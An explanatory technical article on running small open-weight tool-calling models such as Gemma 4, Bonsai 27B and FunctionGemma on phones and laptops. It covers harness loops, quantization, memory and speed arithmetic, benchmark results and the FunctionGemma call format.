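# Small open-weight models with tool calling on phones and laptops

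## What does it mean to run a tool-calling model on your own device?

A language model is a computer program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. A tool-calling model can also write requests for other software to carry out, such as reading this afternoon's calendar or sending a text message. Most people know such models from services like ChatGPT, where the model runs in a data centre and the phone only sends and receives messages. Smaller models now do the same kind of work on the phone or laptop itself. Google's Gemma 4, released in April 2026, is a typical example. Its two smallest versions take up about 1.3 GB and 2.5 GB once compressed and run on phones with 6 GB and 8 GB of memory, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone*.

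### Basic terms

A model's *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, copy and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private. Gemma 4 is open-weight. Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0, which also lets people modify and redistribute the model.

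Models process and generate text as *tokens*, which are often parts of words. *Inference* is running a trained model. On-device inference happens on the user's own phone or laptop, while hosted inference happens over a network on a provider's servers. A *phone-class model* is one whose compressed weights fit in about 4 GB or less, so a good phone can run it. A *laptop-class model* needs more memory than a phone has but runs on a consumer laptop or a single consumer graphics card.

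A *tool call*, or *function call*, is structured output that names a function and its arguments. For example, a call might name "change event" and give the event's identifier and a new time. The call is only text, so it has no effect until other software, called the *harness*, executes it. The harness also supplies the tools and returns the results to the model. An *agent* is a model that a harness runs in a loop, in which the model picks an action, gets the result and picks the next action until the task ends. Willison (2025) crowdsourced 211 definitions of "agent" and, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model.

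### One request on two phones

Suppose a user types: "Move my 3 pm meeting and tell Ana."

On a phone that runs the model itself, the harness is an app, such as Google AI Edge Gallery, Google's demonstration app for open models. The app puts a short description of every available tool in the model's input. Some tools come with the app. For example, the release notes for *google-ai-edge/gallery 1.0.14*, from May 2026, list new skills for creating and reading calendar events. Other tools come from outside through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that programs use to offer tools to models. On Android, an app can also offer its functions to agents on the same phone through an interface named AppFunctions, which makes apps "behave like on-device MCP servers", according to Google's *Integrate your app with the Android intelligence system*.

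The model first calls a tool to get the afternoon's calendar. The app executes the call and adds the result to the model's input, for example a budget meeting at 3 pm and a free slot at 4:30. The user never gave a new time, so the model has to choose one or ask. If it chooses 4:30, it writes calls to change the event, look up Ana's number and send her a message, in turn, and then tells the user the job is done.

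Some harnesses get all the tool calls from the model at once. *TinyAgent* (2024), a research project that built an assistant for Apple's MacBook, describes a request to send two people a calendar invitation. The model writes the whole plan with placeholders for the two email addresses, and the harness looks up the addresses and fills them in before it creates the event.

When the model runs on a server, the app on the phone still executes the calls, because the app has access to the calendar and contacts. But the app has to send the server any information the model uses. In the exchange described in OpenAI's *Function calling*, the app sends the request and the list of tools, receives a call, and runs the code on its own side. It then sends the model the tool definitions, the original prompt, the call and the call's output, and the model either answers or makes another call. By the time Ana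 gets her message, the provider has received the calendar entry, the message text and probably her number.

| Step | Who can see or log it if the phone runs the model | Who can see or log it if a server runs the model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user types the request | The app | The app and the model provider | The user; with a hosted model, also the provider |
| The model writes a call | The app | The app and the model provider | The app; with a hosted model, also the provider |
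| The app changes the meeting | The app, and the calendar company if the calendar syncs | The same | The user, if the app asks first; the calendar company |
| The result goes back to the model | The app | The app and the model provider | The app; with a hosted model, also the provider |
| The message goes to Ana | The app, the messaging service and Ana | The same, plus the provider whose model wrote the text | The user, if the app asks first; the messaging service |

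Moving the model onto the phone removes the model provider, which could otherwise filter requests, keep records, suspend an account, or change the model for every user at once. On the phone, it is mostly up to the user and the app to stop unwanted actions. AI Edge Gallery asks the user to approve each MCP call, but it also has an "Always allow" option that turns this check off.

Local inference makes it unnecessary to send the conversation anywhere, but an app can still send it. Raycast's *Local Models*, part of the manual for a desktop assistant app, states that prompts, attachments and answers stay on the user's machine, but that chat history also goes to the company's cloud if the user has turned on syncing.

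Privacy and offline use are common reasons to run the model locally. Local models can be faster or slower than hosted ones. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) measured a home-automation system in which seven local models took 0.1 to 0.3 seconds for one simple kind of call, while two hosted Claude models took 0.9 and 2.5 seconds. On a heavier step, five of the seven local models were slower than both Claude models. For long jobs, such as booking a whole holiday, Google's *Build intelligent Android apps* (2026) recommends running the agent on a server, because a phone may close the app midway and lose the progress.

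### Local models and the internet

A model that runs on the phone can still use tools that reach the internet. The Decoder's article on Gemma 4 notes that the app's built-in tools need a connection, although its headline claims that no data ever leaves the device. A Wikipedia lookup, for example, has to send at least the search term. MCP traffic can be much more personal. In *A Smarter Google AI Edge Gallery*, Pang, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe Gemma 4 choosing the tool and writing the call on the phone, and an MCP server on the user's home computer or in the cloud executing it. Their examples include searching the user's inbox for bills and fetching the content of any web address.

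Other tools work without a connection. *On-Device Function Calling in Google AI Edge Gallery* (Zheng, Ferev and Law, 2026) demonstrates a small model that creates calendar entries and turns on the flashlight offline. So even when a model runs locally, where the data goes depends on the tools it calls.

### Tool-calling models and agents

A tool-calling model is a model that can write tool calls in a particular format. People often use the term interchangeably with "agent", which means a system built around a model.

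Ollama is a program for running open-weight models on a laptop. An example in its *Web search* gives the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 two tools, one that searches the web and one that fetches a page. Whenever the model's output contains tool calls, the code executes them, adds the results to the conversation and runs the model again. The loop ends when the output contains no calls. When asked about Ollama's new engine, the model searched the web and summarized the results.

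Those few lines of code turn the weights into an agent. Without them, the same file is a chatbot, or a converter that turns one sentence into one command and stops. The person who writes the harness also decides how many rounds the agent may run. Ollama's example sets no limit. O'Reilly (2026), in *An on-device agent for BikeShare using the ML Kit GenAI agent API*, caps a phone agent for finding shared bikes at eight turns. Nobody could tell from the weights alone whether a given copy is used as a chatbot, a converter or an agent, although some models are far too unreliable to be useful in a long loop.

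### Four arrangements that look alike

An app that offers AI "on your device" may use any of four arrangements, which differ in who holds the weights and who can take them away.

The user may have downloaded open weights on purpose, by fetching Qwen through Ollama or picking Gemma 4 in AI Edge Gallery. The download is an ordinary file, so the user can copy it to another machine and keep using it if the developer later withdraws the model.

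People can also get an open-weight model through an app they installed for another reason. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a mobile word-puzzle game that offers Gemma 4 E2B, a 2.6 GB file, on phones with at least 8 GB of memory, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B on phones with at least 2 GB. The game uses its models for puzzles, but Gemma 4 E2B also calls tools in AI Edge Gallery. The game's developer chooses the model and can replace it in an update.

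Some devices have a closed model built into the operating system, such as Gemini Nano on Android or Apple's own model on its devices. Apps send requests to such a model through an interface and never handle the weights, and the maker of the system decides which devices get it. O'Reilly's bike app checks whether Gemini Nano is available and hides its "Ask" button if not. Gemini Nano is easy to confuse with the open-weight Gemma because Gemma 4 is the base for Gemini Nano 4, as McCullough (2026) explains in *Gemma 4*. The first phones with Nano 4 came out in the summer of 2026, and Li (2026), in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*, names Google's Pixel 11 series and Samsung's Galaxy Z Flip8 and Fold8 models. McCullough's figure of over 140 million devices with Gemini Nano is thus a count of devices with the closed model and doesn't measure how many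 people have Gemma.

Finally, a local app may call a remote model. Ollama also offers this. datawookie's *Ollama Cloud* (2026) shows a user running OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model with 120 billion parameters that is too big for the laptop, by signing in and adding "cloud" to the model's name. The usual commands all still work. Although gpt-oss is open-weight, it is never copied to the laptop, and the company that hosts it can cut off access at any time.

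Software makers have reasons to hide these differences from programmers, and so from users. Since June 2026, developers for Apple's devices have been able to call Claude and Gemini through the same programming interface they use for Apple's own models, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (2026). Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* also lists open source models. Two apps built on that interface can look identical even if one sends the user's text to a server and the other processes it on the device.

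These arrangements also matter for regulation. A *tool-AI regime* is a set of rules that allows AI systems serving as bounded tools and restricts autonomous, general agents. Such rules are easiest to enforce on hosted models, because a regulator can order a provider to log, limit or switch off what its servers do. There is no equivalent control over the *on-device stock*, meaning all copies of open-weight, tool-calling models already stored on personal devices. Some of these copies were downloaded by users and others came with apps, and nobody has an exact count of either. The same model file can serve as a simple tool or as an agent, so a rule against agents would have to apply to the harness, which may be a page of code on someone's laptop. How much the on-device stock would weaken a tool-AI regime depends on how many copies exist and how well they work as agents.

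### From trained specialists to general models

In 2024, researchers got small models to call tools by training them for a short, fixed list of functions. *Octopus v2*, for example, trained Google's Gemma 2B on 20 Android functions, such as setting an alarm or sending a text. Each function became a special token in the model's vocabulary, so adding a function required more training. The model chose correctly in 99.5% of test cases, compared with 98.6% for GPT-4, then among the strongest hosted models. A compressed version completed a call in 1.1 to 1.7 seconds on a standard Android phone. The test covered the same 20 functions as the training and used requests generated by another model, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model would handle unfamiliar tools.

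*TinyAgent* describes a MacBook assistant that can call 16 functions, including ones for email, contacts, calendar and notes. A plan counted as correct only if it contained the right calls with the right dependencies between them. Before special training, a model with 1.1 billion parameters produced a correct plan 12.7% of the time. After training on 80,000 synthetic examples, it reached 78.9%, about the same as GPT-4-Turbo's 79.1%.

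In 2025, Google and Apple released software that lets phone apps use tool calling with on-device models. In May, *On-device small language models with multimodality, RAG, and Function Calling* (Sherwood, Chan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Google library for Android, a ready-made harness that registers an app's functions, parses the model's response and calls the function. The Decoder's *Apple's new Foundation Models framework adds on-device AI to apps* reported that Apple followed at its developer conference that year with a framework that gives apps access to its on-device model, including tool calling. In December, Google released FunctionGemma, a model with only 270 million parameters. It still needed task-specific training to perform well: Google's *FunctionGemma* reports 58% accuracy on a test of phone commands before that training and 85% after.

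In April 2026, Google advertised Gemma 4 as capable of multi-step planning and autonomous action on phones "without specialized fine-tuning", so developers no longer had to train the model for new tools and could describe them in plain text instead. By November, Google also had an interface that runs Gemini Nano as an agent, with an app's own functions as its tools. O'Reilly's bike agent used this interface with three functions and took only a few lines of code to create. Most of its written instructions covered which tool the model should call and when, including an order never to guess latitude and longitude.

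## How does a language model fit and run on a phone or laptop?

To run a language model, a phone or laptop has to hold the model's weights in memory and read most of them again for every token the model generates. The amount of memory determines which models fit, and the speed of the memory largely determines how fast they generate text. Simple arithmetic gives fairly close estimates of both.

### The size of the weights

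The formula for size is:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each. Gemma 4 E2B has 5.1 billion parameters in total, according to Google DeepMind's model card, so at 16 bits it would take up 10.2 GB, which is too much for almost any phone. *Quantization* means storing the weights with fewer bits. In a typical 4-bit scheme, software splits the weights into small groups, stores one scale factor for each group, and rounds every weight to one of 16 levels. At 4 bits, E2B should take up 5.1 billion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 2.55 GB. Willison (2026), in *Google AI Edge Gallery*, reports a 2.54 GB download on an iPhone.

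The match isn't always this good, because scale factors take up space and many files keep some weights at higher precision. For example, PrismML, a company that compresses models, reports in its model card *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* that a popular "4-bit" file of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B averages 5.2 bits per weight and takes up 17.6 GB. At 4 bits per weight, the formula would give less than 14 GB.

A phone also doesn't give an app all of its memory. An iPhone with 12 GB has about 6 GB available for a model and its working data, according to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026). Developers of mass-market apps may have far less memory to work with. In *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report*, Alibaba's MNN Team (2026) set a limit of 300 MB of peak memory and a target of 200 tokens a second, and tried models from 50 million to 1.3 billion parameters on an iPad Pro with an M5 chip. The largest that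 met both conditions had about 300 million parameters. The finished model is a 173 MB file and uses 228 MB of memory at its peak. The team tested it on knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following, but not on tool calling.

### Gemma 4 E2B in less than 1.5 GB

Google says E2B can run in less than 1.5 GB of memory on some devices, over 1 GB less than its download size. This is possible because more than half of the model's parameters are in lookup tables.

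The "E" in E2B stands for "effective", because only 2.3 billion of the 5.1 billion parameters do the main computation. The other 2.8 billion are embeddings, lists of numbers that represent tokens. Most models have one embedding per token, at the start. Gemma 4's small versions use *per-layer embeddings*, which give each layer (E2B has 35) its own small embedding for every token in the vocabulary. To process a token, the model looks up only that token's entries. With a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, each token's entries come to roughly 10,700 numbers, or about 5 KB at 4 bits per number.

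The app can therefore leave the tables in the phone's storage and *memory-map* them, so that the operating system loads only the parts the model uses. Storage is much slower than memory, but 5 KB is very little to fetch. The remaining 2.3 billion parameters take up 1.15 GB at 4 bits, and less if Google stores some of them at 2 bits, which its software supports. This is probably also why The Decoder's article on Gemma 4 listed E2B at only 1.3 GB.

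### Bonsai 27B

PrismML's Bonsai 27B, released in July 2026, uses much more extreme quantization. PrismML shrank Qwen3.6 27B from about 54 GB at 16 bits to 3.9 GB, small enough to run on an iPhone 17 Pro Max.

In this 1-bit version, the file stores only a sign for each weight, plus or minus, and every group of 128 weights shares one 16-bit scale factor. If a group's scale is 0.02, every weight in it is either 0.02 or −0.02. Each weight takes up an average of 1 + 16 ÷ 128 = 1.125 bits, so 27.3 billion weights take up about 3.8 GB.

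PrismML also made a *ternary* version, in which each weight is zero, plus the scale, or minus the scale. A choice among three values carries about 1.58 bits of information, and the scale factors bring the total to 1.71 bits per weight, or 5.9 GB for the whole model. But current software uses 2 bits to store each ternary weight, so the model takes up about 7.2 GB. That is too big for an iPhone, so the ternary version is better suited to laptops, while the 1-bit version just about fits on a phone.

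### Writing: the decode stage

Inference has two stages. In *prefill*, the model reads the input, and in *decode*, it writes the output one token at a time.

During decode, the processor has to fetch the weights from memory for every token, because they are far too big for the small, fast memory inside the chip. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, estimate the time for one step as the longer of two times: the time it takes to move the weights, and the time it takes to do about two arithmetic operations per weight. When a device writes a single answer for a single user, moving the weights usually takes longer. This gives a ceiling on speed:

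maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The memory of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, can move about 17 GB a second. If E2B's effective parameters are stored at 4 bits, the model reads about 1.15 GB per token, so it can generate at most about 15 tokens a second. Google reports 7.6, which is plausible because real programs don't reach the full bandwidth and the processor must also unpack the compressed weights. Reading the whole 2.54 GB file for every token would limit the Pi to 6.7 tokens a second. The reported speed is higher, which is evidence that the Pi doesn't read most of the lookup tables for each token.

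Storing weights with fewer bits saves memory and speeds up decoding, but the speedup isn't proportional to the memory saved. *Bonsai-27B for hipfire (.hfq)*, a third-party conversion of Bonsai, includes measurements from a Strix Halo, an AMD chip for laptops and small desktops. The 1-bit file is 47% smaller than the ternary file but decodes only 26% faster, at 28.2 tokens a second against 22.4.

Much of the processor's computing power is idle while it waits for weights. *Speculative decoding* uses some of this spare capacity. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass over its weights. Running the draft model also takes time, so the method only speeds up generation if the main model accepts enough of the proposed tokens. The MNN Team got an average speed-up of 1.65 times on the iPad, but only 1.15 times on an Android device with a Snapdragon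 8 Gen 5 chip, where ordinary chat became 12% slower.

### Reading: the prefill stage

In prefill, the whole input is available from the start, so the processor can use each weight it fetches for many tokens at once. This makes computing power matter more than memory bandwidth. The same Raspberry Pi that writes 7.6 tokens a second can read 133. Google reports that the neural processing unit (NPU) in Qualcomm's Dragonwing IQ8 chip, which is dedicated hardware for such calculations, reads 3,700 tokens a second and writes 31. That is about 28 times the Pi's reading speed but only about 4 times its writing speed.

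Even within one device, one processor can be faster at reading text and another at writing it. On the Snapdragon 8 Gen 5, the MNN Team's small model reads 3,403 tokens a second on the graphics processor and 930 on the main processor, but it writes 138 tokens a second on the graphics processor and 251 on the main processor.

Prefill speed matters a lot for agents, because tool descriptions and call results make their input much longer than a short chat's. If the descriptions alone come to 4,000 tokens, the Pi takes about 30 seconds before the model can start writing, and the Qualcomm NPU takes about one second.

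The table applies the same arithmetic to other devices, assuming 50 tokens per tool call. The Bonsai speeds come from PrismML's model card for the 1-bit version, which the Hugging Face user squ0sh reposted in *Bonsai 27B mlx 1bit*. Most of the reading speeds are for 512-token inputs, so real waits for 4,000 tokens may be longer.

| Device and model | Reads (tokens/s) | Writes (tokens/s) | Time to read 4,000 tokens | Time to write a 50-token call | Speeds from |
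|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5, Gemma 4 E2B | 133 | 7.6 | 30 s | 6.6 s | Google |
| Qualcomm Dragonwing IQ8 (NPU), Gemma 4 E2B | 3,700 | 31 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | Google |
| Snapdragon 8 Gen 5 (graphics processor), Qwen3 0.6B | 1,627 | 93 | 2.5 s | 0.5 s | MNN Team |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, 1-bit Bonsai 27B | 111 | 11 | 36 s | 4.5 s | squ0sh |
| Apple M5 Pro laptop, 1-bit Bonsai 27B | 421 | 44.2 | 9.5 s | 1.1 s | squ0sh |

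Bonsai fits on an iPhone, but it reads a long list of tools about as slowly there as E2B does on a Raspberry Pi. PrismML's video of agent tasks on an iPhone is labeled "Cached & Prefilled Image Context", so it leaves out some of this wait.

### The key-value cache

For each token it processes, a model stores some intermediate results, the keys and values, that later tokens will need. This *key-value cache* lets the model generate each new token without reprocessing the whole conversation. It also saves an agent from reprocessing the tool descriptions at every step, provided that the harness leaves the beginning of the input unchanged and the app stays in memory.

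The cache grows with the length of the text. On a laptop, 1-bit Bonsai needs 5.2 GB in total with 4,000 tokens of text and 11.6 GB with 100,000, according to the card that squ0sh reposted. That is about 67 KB for each extra token. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers keep a full cache; if all of them did, the cache would grow roughly four times as fast. Quantizing the cache to 4 bits reduces the total for 100,000 tokens to about 6.8 GB.

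With an uncompressed cache and the software it uses on Apple devices, Bonsai needs 5.9 GB of memory at 4,000 tokens, almost all of the 6 GB available on an iPhone. Compressing the cache leaves room for a longer conversation, but PrismML's advertised maximum of 262,000 tokens still takes about 9.4 GB, so in practice only laptops can use it.

Gemma 4 limits the cache in another way. Some of its layers use the whole text, while others use only a fixed number of recent tokens (512 in E2B), so the cache for those layers can discard anything older.

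### Mixture-of-experts models

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. The parameters it uses for a given token, called *active parameters*, can be a small part of the total. Gemma 4 26B A4B has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active. For each token, it uses 8 of 128 experts, plus one that is always on.

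At 4 bits, the mixture-of-experts model's weights take up about 12.6 GB, but it reads only 1.9 GB of them per token. The ordinary, or *dense*, Gemma 4 31B takes up 15.4 GB and reads all of it for each token. A laptop with a memory bandwidth of 150 GB a second would therefore generate at most about 79 tokens a second with the mixture-of-experts model and 10 with the dense one.

This is a good trade for a laptop with plenty of memory. Phones have little to spare, so the MNN Team rejected the design for its own model. The team adds that experts are scattered across memory, which makes them slower to fetch than one continuous block.

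### Heat and battery

Phones have no room for the cooling that laptops have. When the chip gets too hot, the phone lowers the chip's clock speed, and the model slows down.

In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-bit version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B on several devices and had it write the same kind of essay 20 times in a row on each. An iPhone 16 Pro lost about 40% of its top speed within three runs and settled at around 24 tokens a second. Those three runs produced only about 2,500 tokens, which an agent that reasons at length could write in a single task. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra lost about 15% over the 20 runs and fell to around 10 tokens a second. A laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4050 held 132 tokens a second on battery power without overheating, although the battery limited its graphics chip to less than half its rated power.

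*Sustainability Is Not Linear (2026)* points out that throttling can increase a phone's total energy use, because the slower phone has to work for longer. The paper recommends that assistants switch to a smaller model or write shorter answers when the phone gets hot.

In PrismML's battery test on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, 1-bit Bonsai generated 672 tokens for each 1% of charge, or about 67,000 on a full battery, though PrismML describes its energy figures for the iPhone as approximate. At the sustained speed of 10.8 tokens a second, this would empty the battery in about 1 hour and 45 minutes. A task for which the model writes 5,000 tokens would take almost 8 minutes and use 7% of the battery, not counting the time to read the input. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* reports that the phone slowed down slightly after a little over five minutes. The iPhone 16 Pro slowed down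 much more, but it was running a different model on different software.

PrismML overstates its energy advantage over data-centre chips. The company measured 0.275 milliwatt-hours per token on an M5 Pro laptop and calls this an order of magnitude better, but its own range for those chips, 0.63 to 1.32, is only about two to five times as high.

### What compression costs Bonsai

PrismML tested both versions of Bonsai against the original model on 15 benchmarks, two of which involve tools. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model makes the right tool calls. In τ²-bench, the model serves a simulated customer over many turns while following a company's policy. All scores below are PrismML's own.

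| Test | Original, 16-bit | Ternary | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 benchmarks | 85.1 | 80.5 | 76.1 |
| Mathematics (4 benchmarks) | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| BFCL v3 | 77.1 | 74.4 | 70.7 |
| τ²-bench | 82.9 | 73.6 | 61.3 |

Tool calling roughly "stays within a few points of full precision" on BFCL, as PrismML announced, but on τ²-bench the 1-bit model loses over 21 points, which raises its failure rate from 17% to 39%. Long tasks probably suffer more because small losses add up. An agent that has to get ten steps right in a row succeeds 82% of the time if each step is 98% reliable, but only 60% of the time if each is 95% reliable.

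The scores also come from runs on data-centre hardware, where the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. An iPhone would take about three minutes to generate 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

The conventional "4-bit" file of the same model averages 85.0, almost the same as the original, and a conventional "2-bit" file averages 72.7. Bonsai's 1-bit version scores higher than the "2-bit" file at less than half the size. However, someone whose laptop can hold the 17.6 GB file has little reason to accept Bonsai's loss of quality.

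Independent tests mostly cover code and mathematics. Galanti and colleagues at Apple and Texas A&M compared 1-bit Bonsai with the 16-bit original on four coding benchmarks. With one attempt per problem, Bonsai scored 2.2 to 8.3 points lower, which broadly supports PrismML's claim that coding ability mostly survives. The Decoder reports that PrismML's chief executive has confirmed Apple is testing the technology, so this comparison isn't fully independent.

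The same researchers found that Bonsai could make up the difference with two to four attempts per problem, if the software ran each program against tests and picked one that passed. With 50 attempts at each problem, Bonsai solved nearly the same share as the original. So compression mostly made the model less reliable on problems it could still solve. This method would be harder to use for tool calls, because there is usually no automatic test for which of four draft messages to Ana is right.

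PrismML's smaller models lose much more accuracy when compressed. *ThinkBit (2026)* includes an outside test of the 1.7-billion-parameter Bonsai on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The 16-bit original scored 91.2, the ternary version 46.4 and the 1-bit version 28.7. PrismML reports 98.0 on the same benchmark for the 1-bit 27B model. The set-ups differ, but extreme compression seems to reduce accuracy much less in a larger model than in a small one. The loss is also easy to miss because the drop can be much smaller on other benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the 1.7B model's score fell only from 41.5 to 37.2 with 1-bit compression.

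There is very little outside evidence of how well Bonsai 27B calls tools, and no one outside PrismML appears to have published a tool-calling score for it. According to a note accompanying LM Studio Community's *Bonsai 27B GGUF*, a conversion of the 1-bit version, the model managed several calls at once and a three-stage workflow. This shows that the model can call tools, but not how often it succeeds.

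### Quantization and tool calls in other models

Research on other models shows more clearly how quantization affects agents. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters at six levels of precision. The models received requests in Polish and had five weather tools with English names. Performance collapsed in all three between 3 bits and 2 bits. The best model, which had 11 billion parameters, fell from a 72% success rate to 4.5%. At 2 bits, it mostly made up an answer at the first step without doing the work, while the 7-billion-parameter model typically generated thousands of tokens before failing.

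The result shows that if someone uses a 2-bit file to fit an ordinary model on a phone, the model may still chat but no longer be able to act as an agent. This may not apply to Bonsai, because the files tested were conventional.

The measured effect of quantization can depend on how answers are graded. In an earlier run, Prejzner's models seemed to get much worse between 4 bits and 3 bits, until he found that his grading program was rejecting correct answers because of rounding. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit models recover when a tool temporarily fails. With one prompt, the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B did 28 points better than the 4-bit version. When Hu scored the same logs with stricter rules about the output format, the 8-bit version did 15 points worse. The study had only 20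 tasks, but it is a good reason to distrust any single measurement of how much quantization hurts a model.

At 4 bits, the usual precision for local models, models tend to keep their final scores but behave differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding models on difficult programming problems, with and without a tool that runs Python code. None of the models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy at 4 bits, although they solved so few problems that the study could easily have missed a moderate loss. At 16 bits, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 17 problems without the tool and 10 with it. With one of the two 4-bit methods, it solved none without the tool and 25 with it. With the other method, Devstral Small tried to use the tool half as often as it did at 16 bits.

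*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how an agent can get worse while its score stays nearly the same. The researchers ran Gemma 4 31B at 16 bits and at 4 bits on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as ones for changing settings on their phone. The model tried to call tools that weren't on its own list, nearly always the customer's, in 19.5% of its calls at 16 bits and 38.3% at 4 bits. Its final score fell only from 66.7 to 65.4, because τ²-bench allows ten failed calls per task and the model usually recovered. When the researchers counted only the tasks it completed with at most two failed calls, the 4-bit version scored almost 17 points lower than the 16-bit version.

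Quantization mostly made Gemma repeat mistakes it already made at 16 bits, and created hardly any new ones. A prompt that told Gemma to work out what had gone wrong and correct the call removed the added errors. Qwen3.6 27B almost never called a missing tool at 16 bits, and 4-bit weights made no significant difference. At 8 bits, neither model called missing tools significantly more often than at 16 bits.

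These tests ran on data-centre hardware, where a failed call matters little. On a phone, the model has to write the bad call, process the error message and write another call, all at the speeds in the table above. In the telecom tasks, the 4-bit Gemma made 9.4 calls per task instead of 7.3, so even when it finishes as many tasks, it needs more time and battery.

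## How does a small model call a tool, and how is it trained to?

A model and its harness exchange tool calls and results as text in an agreed format. FunctionGemma, Google's 270-million-parameter model for calling functions, is a convenient example because it does little else and its format is public.

### One request and two calls

Suppose a user types "Text Ana that the meeting moved to 4:30", and the app has one function that finds phone numbers and another that sends text messages. For each function, the app's developer has written a *schema* that gives the function's name, a plain-English description, the parameters with their types, and which parameters the model must fill in.

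The model needs all of this as one long string. The *chat template*, a small program that comes with the model, builds the string from the schemas and messages. It also adds special tokens, which mark the start and end of each declaration, message, call and result. Leaving out those markers, the context grows like this in FunctionGemma's format:

1. The template writes a fixed opening line, "You are a model that can do function calling with the following functions", and then declares each function. The first declaration is `declaration:find_contact{description:Finds a phone number.,parameters:{properties:{name:{description:Name of the contact.,type:STRING}},required:[name],type:OBJECT}}`. The one for `send_sms` looks similar. The user's request comes next.
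2. The model writes `call:find_contact{name:Ana}` and a marker that ends the call. The harness stops the model there.
3. The harness splits the call into a name and arguments, looks up Ana in the contacts, and adds `response:find_contact{phone_number:+14165550101}` to the context.
4. The model runs again on the longer text and writes `call:send_sms{message:The meeting moved to 4:30.,recipient:+14165550101}`. It couldn't have written this call earlier, because Ana's number wasn't in the context.
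5. The harness sends the message and adds `response:send_sms{status:sent}`.
6. The model writes "I told Ana that the meeting moved to 4:30." This contains no call, so the loop ends.

An app shouldn't rely on the original FunctionGemma for requests in which one tool call needs another's result. *FunctionGemma 270M Mobile Exports*, a set of conversions for phones, warns that Google trained the model for single calls and for several independent calls at once. For these requests, a developer has to fine-tune the model or let the app manage the steps, for example by having the app look up a number that the next call needs.

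Bugs in the harness can look like failures of the model. In llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, the parser for FunctionGemma used to stop at the first closing brace, even if the brace was part of a value, so a text message containing "}" would have broken the call. The correction, *fix(functiongemma): parser and template bug fixes*, also repaired a template that showed the model its earlier calls in the wrong format. Such a mismatch can hurt tool calling because, as Google staff explained in *Best way to finetune for structured final output instead of plain text*, FunctionGemma learned to call tools only with one exact format for tool definitions.

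Gemma 4 goes through the same cycle with different markers. In its guide to the process, Google tells developers to check the name and arguments of every call before running it. The guide's demonstration code runs whatever function the model names, so Google warns against using it in a real app and suggests allowing only a fixed list of tools.

Gemma 4 can also reason before it writes a call, which Google says makes its calls much more accurate. In the guide's example, the user asks whether it's a good time for a run in Seoul, and the model writes about 180 words of reasoning before a one-line request for the weather. On a Raspberry Pi 5, E2B would take roughly half a minute to write the reasoning alone.

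### Constrained decoding

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one of the likely ones. *Constrained decoding* narrows the choice. The software turns the schemas into a grammar, works out which tokens could come next in a valid call, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. For a legal token t, the new probability is:

p′(t) = p(t) ÷ (sum of p over all legal tokens)

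Constrained decoding guarantees valid syntax, but it doesn't change the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens. If the model assigns the highest probability to the wrong function and that function is on the list of available tools, it will still choose it.

A grammar can also limit the values in a call. The model card for *Needle 2*, a 45-million-parameter tool caller from Cactus, includes a function that sends money. The function accepts only amounts up to $10,000 and recipients whose handles start with "@". The model therefore can't write a call that sends $50,000, but it can still send $500 when the user asked for $50, or send the money to the wrong person.

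In *Needle 2 — Automaticity V9 (negative result)*, by the developer turnercore, a fine-tuned Needle 2 produced valid output for all 1,050 requests in a private test, but only 70.4% of its answers were right. It chose the wrong tool 307 times and the wrong arguments only 4 times. In most of these errors, the user had asked for an action and the model returned an empty list of calls, which is valid syntax.

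Constrained decoding also reduces computation. Cactus reports that its software skips up to 98% of the computation for scoring the vocabulary when the grammar leaves few options. Some models hardly need help with syntax, though. In Cactus' run of the function-calling benchmark BFCL, FunctionGemma's output was always well-formed, but its average score was only 46.1%.

### Skills

A *skill* is a set of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with code, that the harness adds to the context only when the model requests it. In the talk *From 46% to 90%*, Brick (2026), an engineer on Google's AI Edge team, describes how Gemma 4 uses skills in AI Edge Gallery. At first, the context contains only a short description of each skill. If the user asks to see Google's office on a map, the model picks the map skill and calls a tool that loads the skill's full instructions. It then follows them and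 calls another tool to display the map.

Loading a skill's instructions only when they are needed saves time. Suppose an app has eight skills, each with a 20-token description and 300 tokens of instructions. Loading everything at the start would add 2,560 tokens, which a Raspberry Pi 5 running Gemma 4 E2B would take about 19 seconds to process. Loading only the descriptions and one skill's instructions would take about 3.5 seconds.

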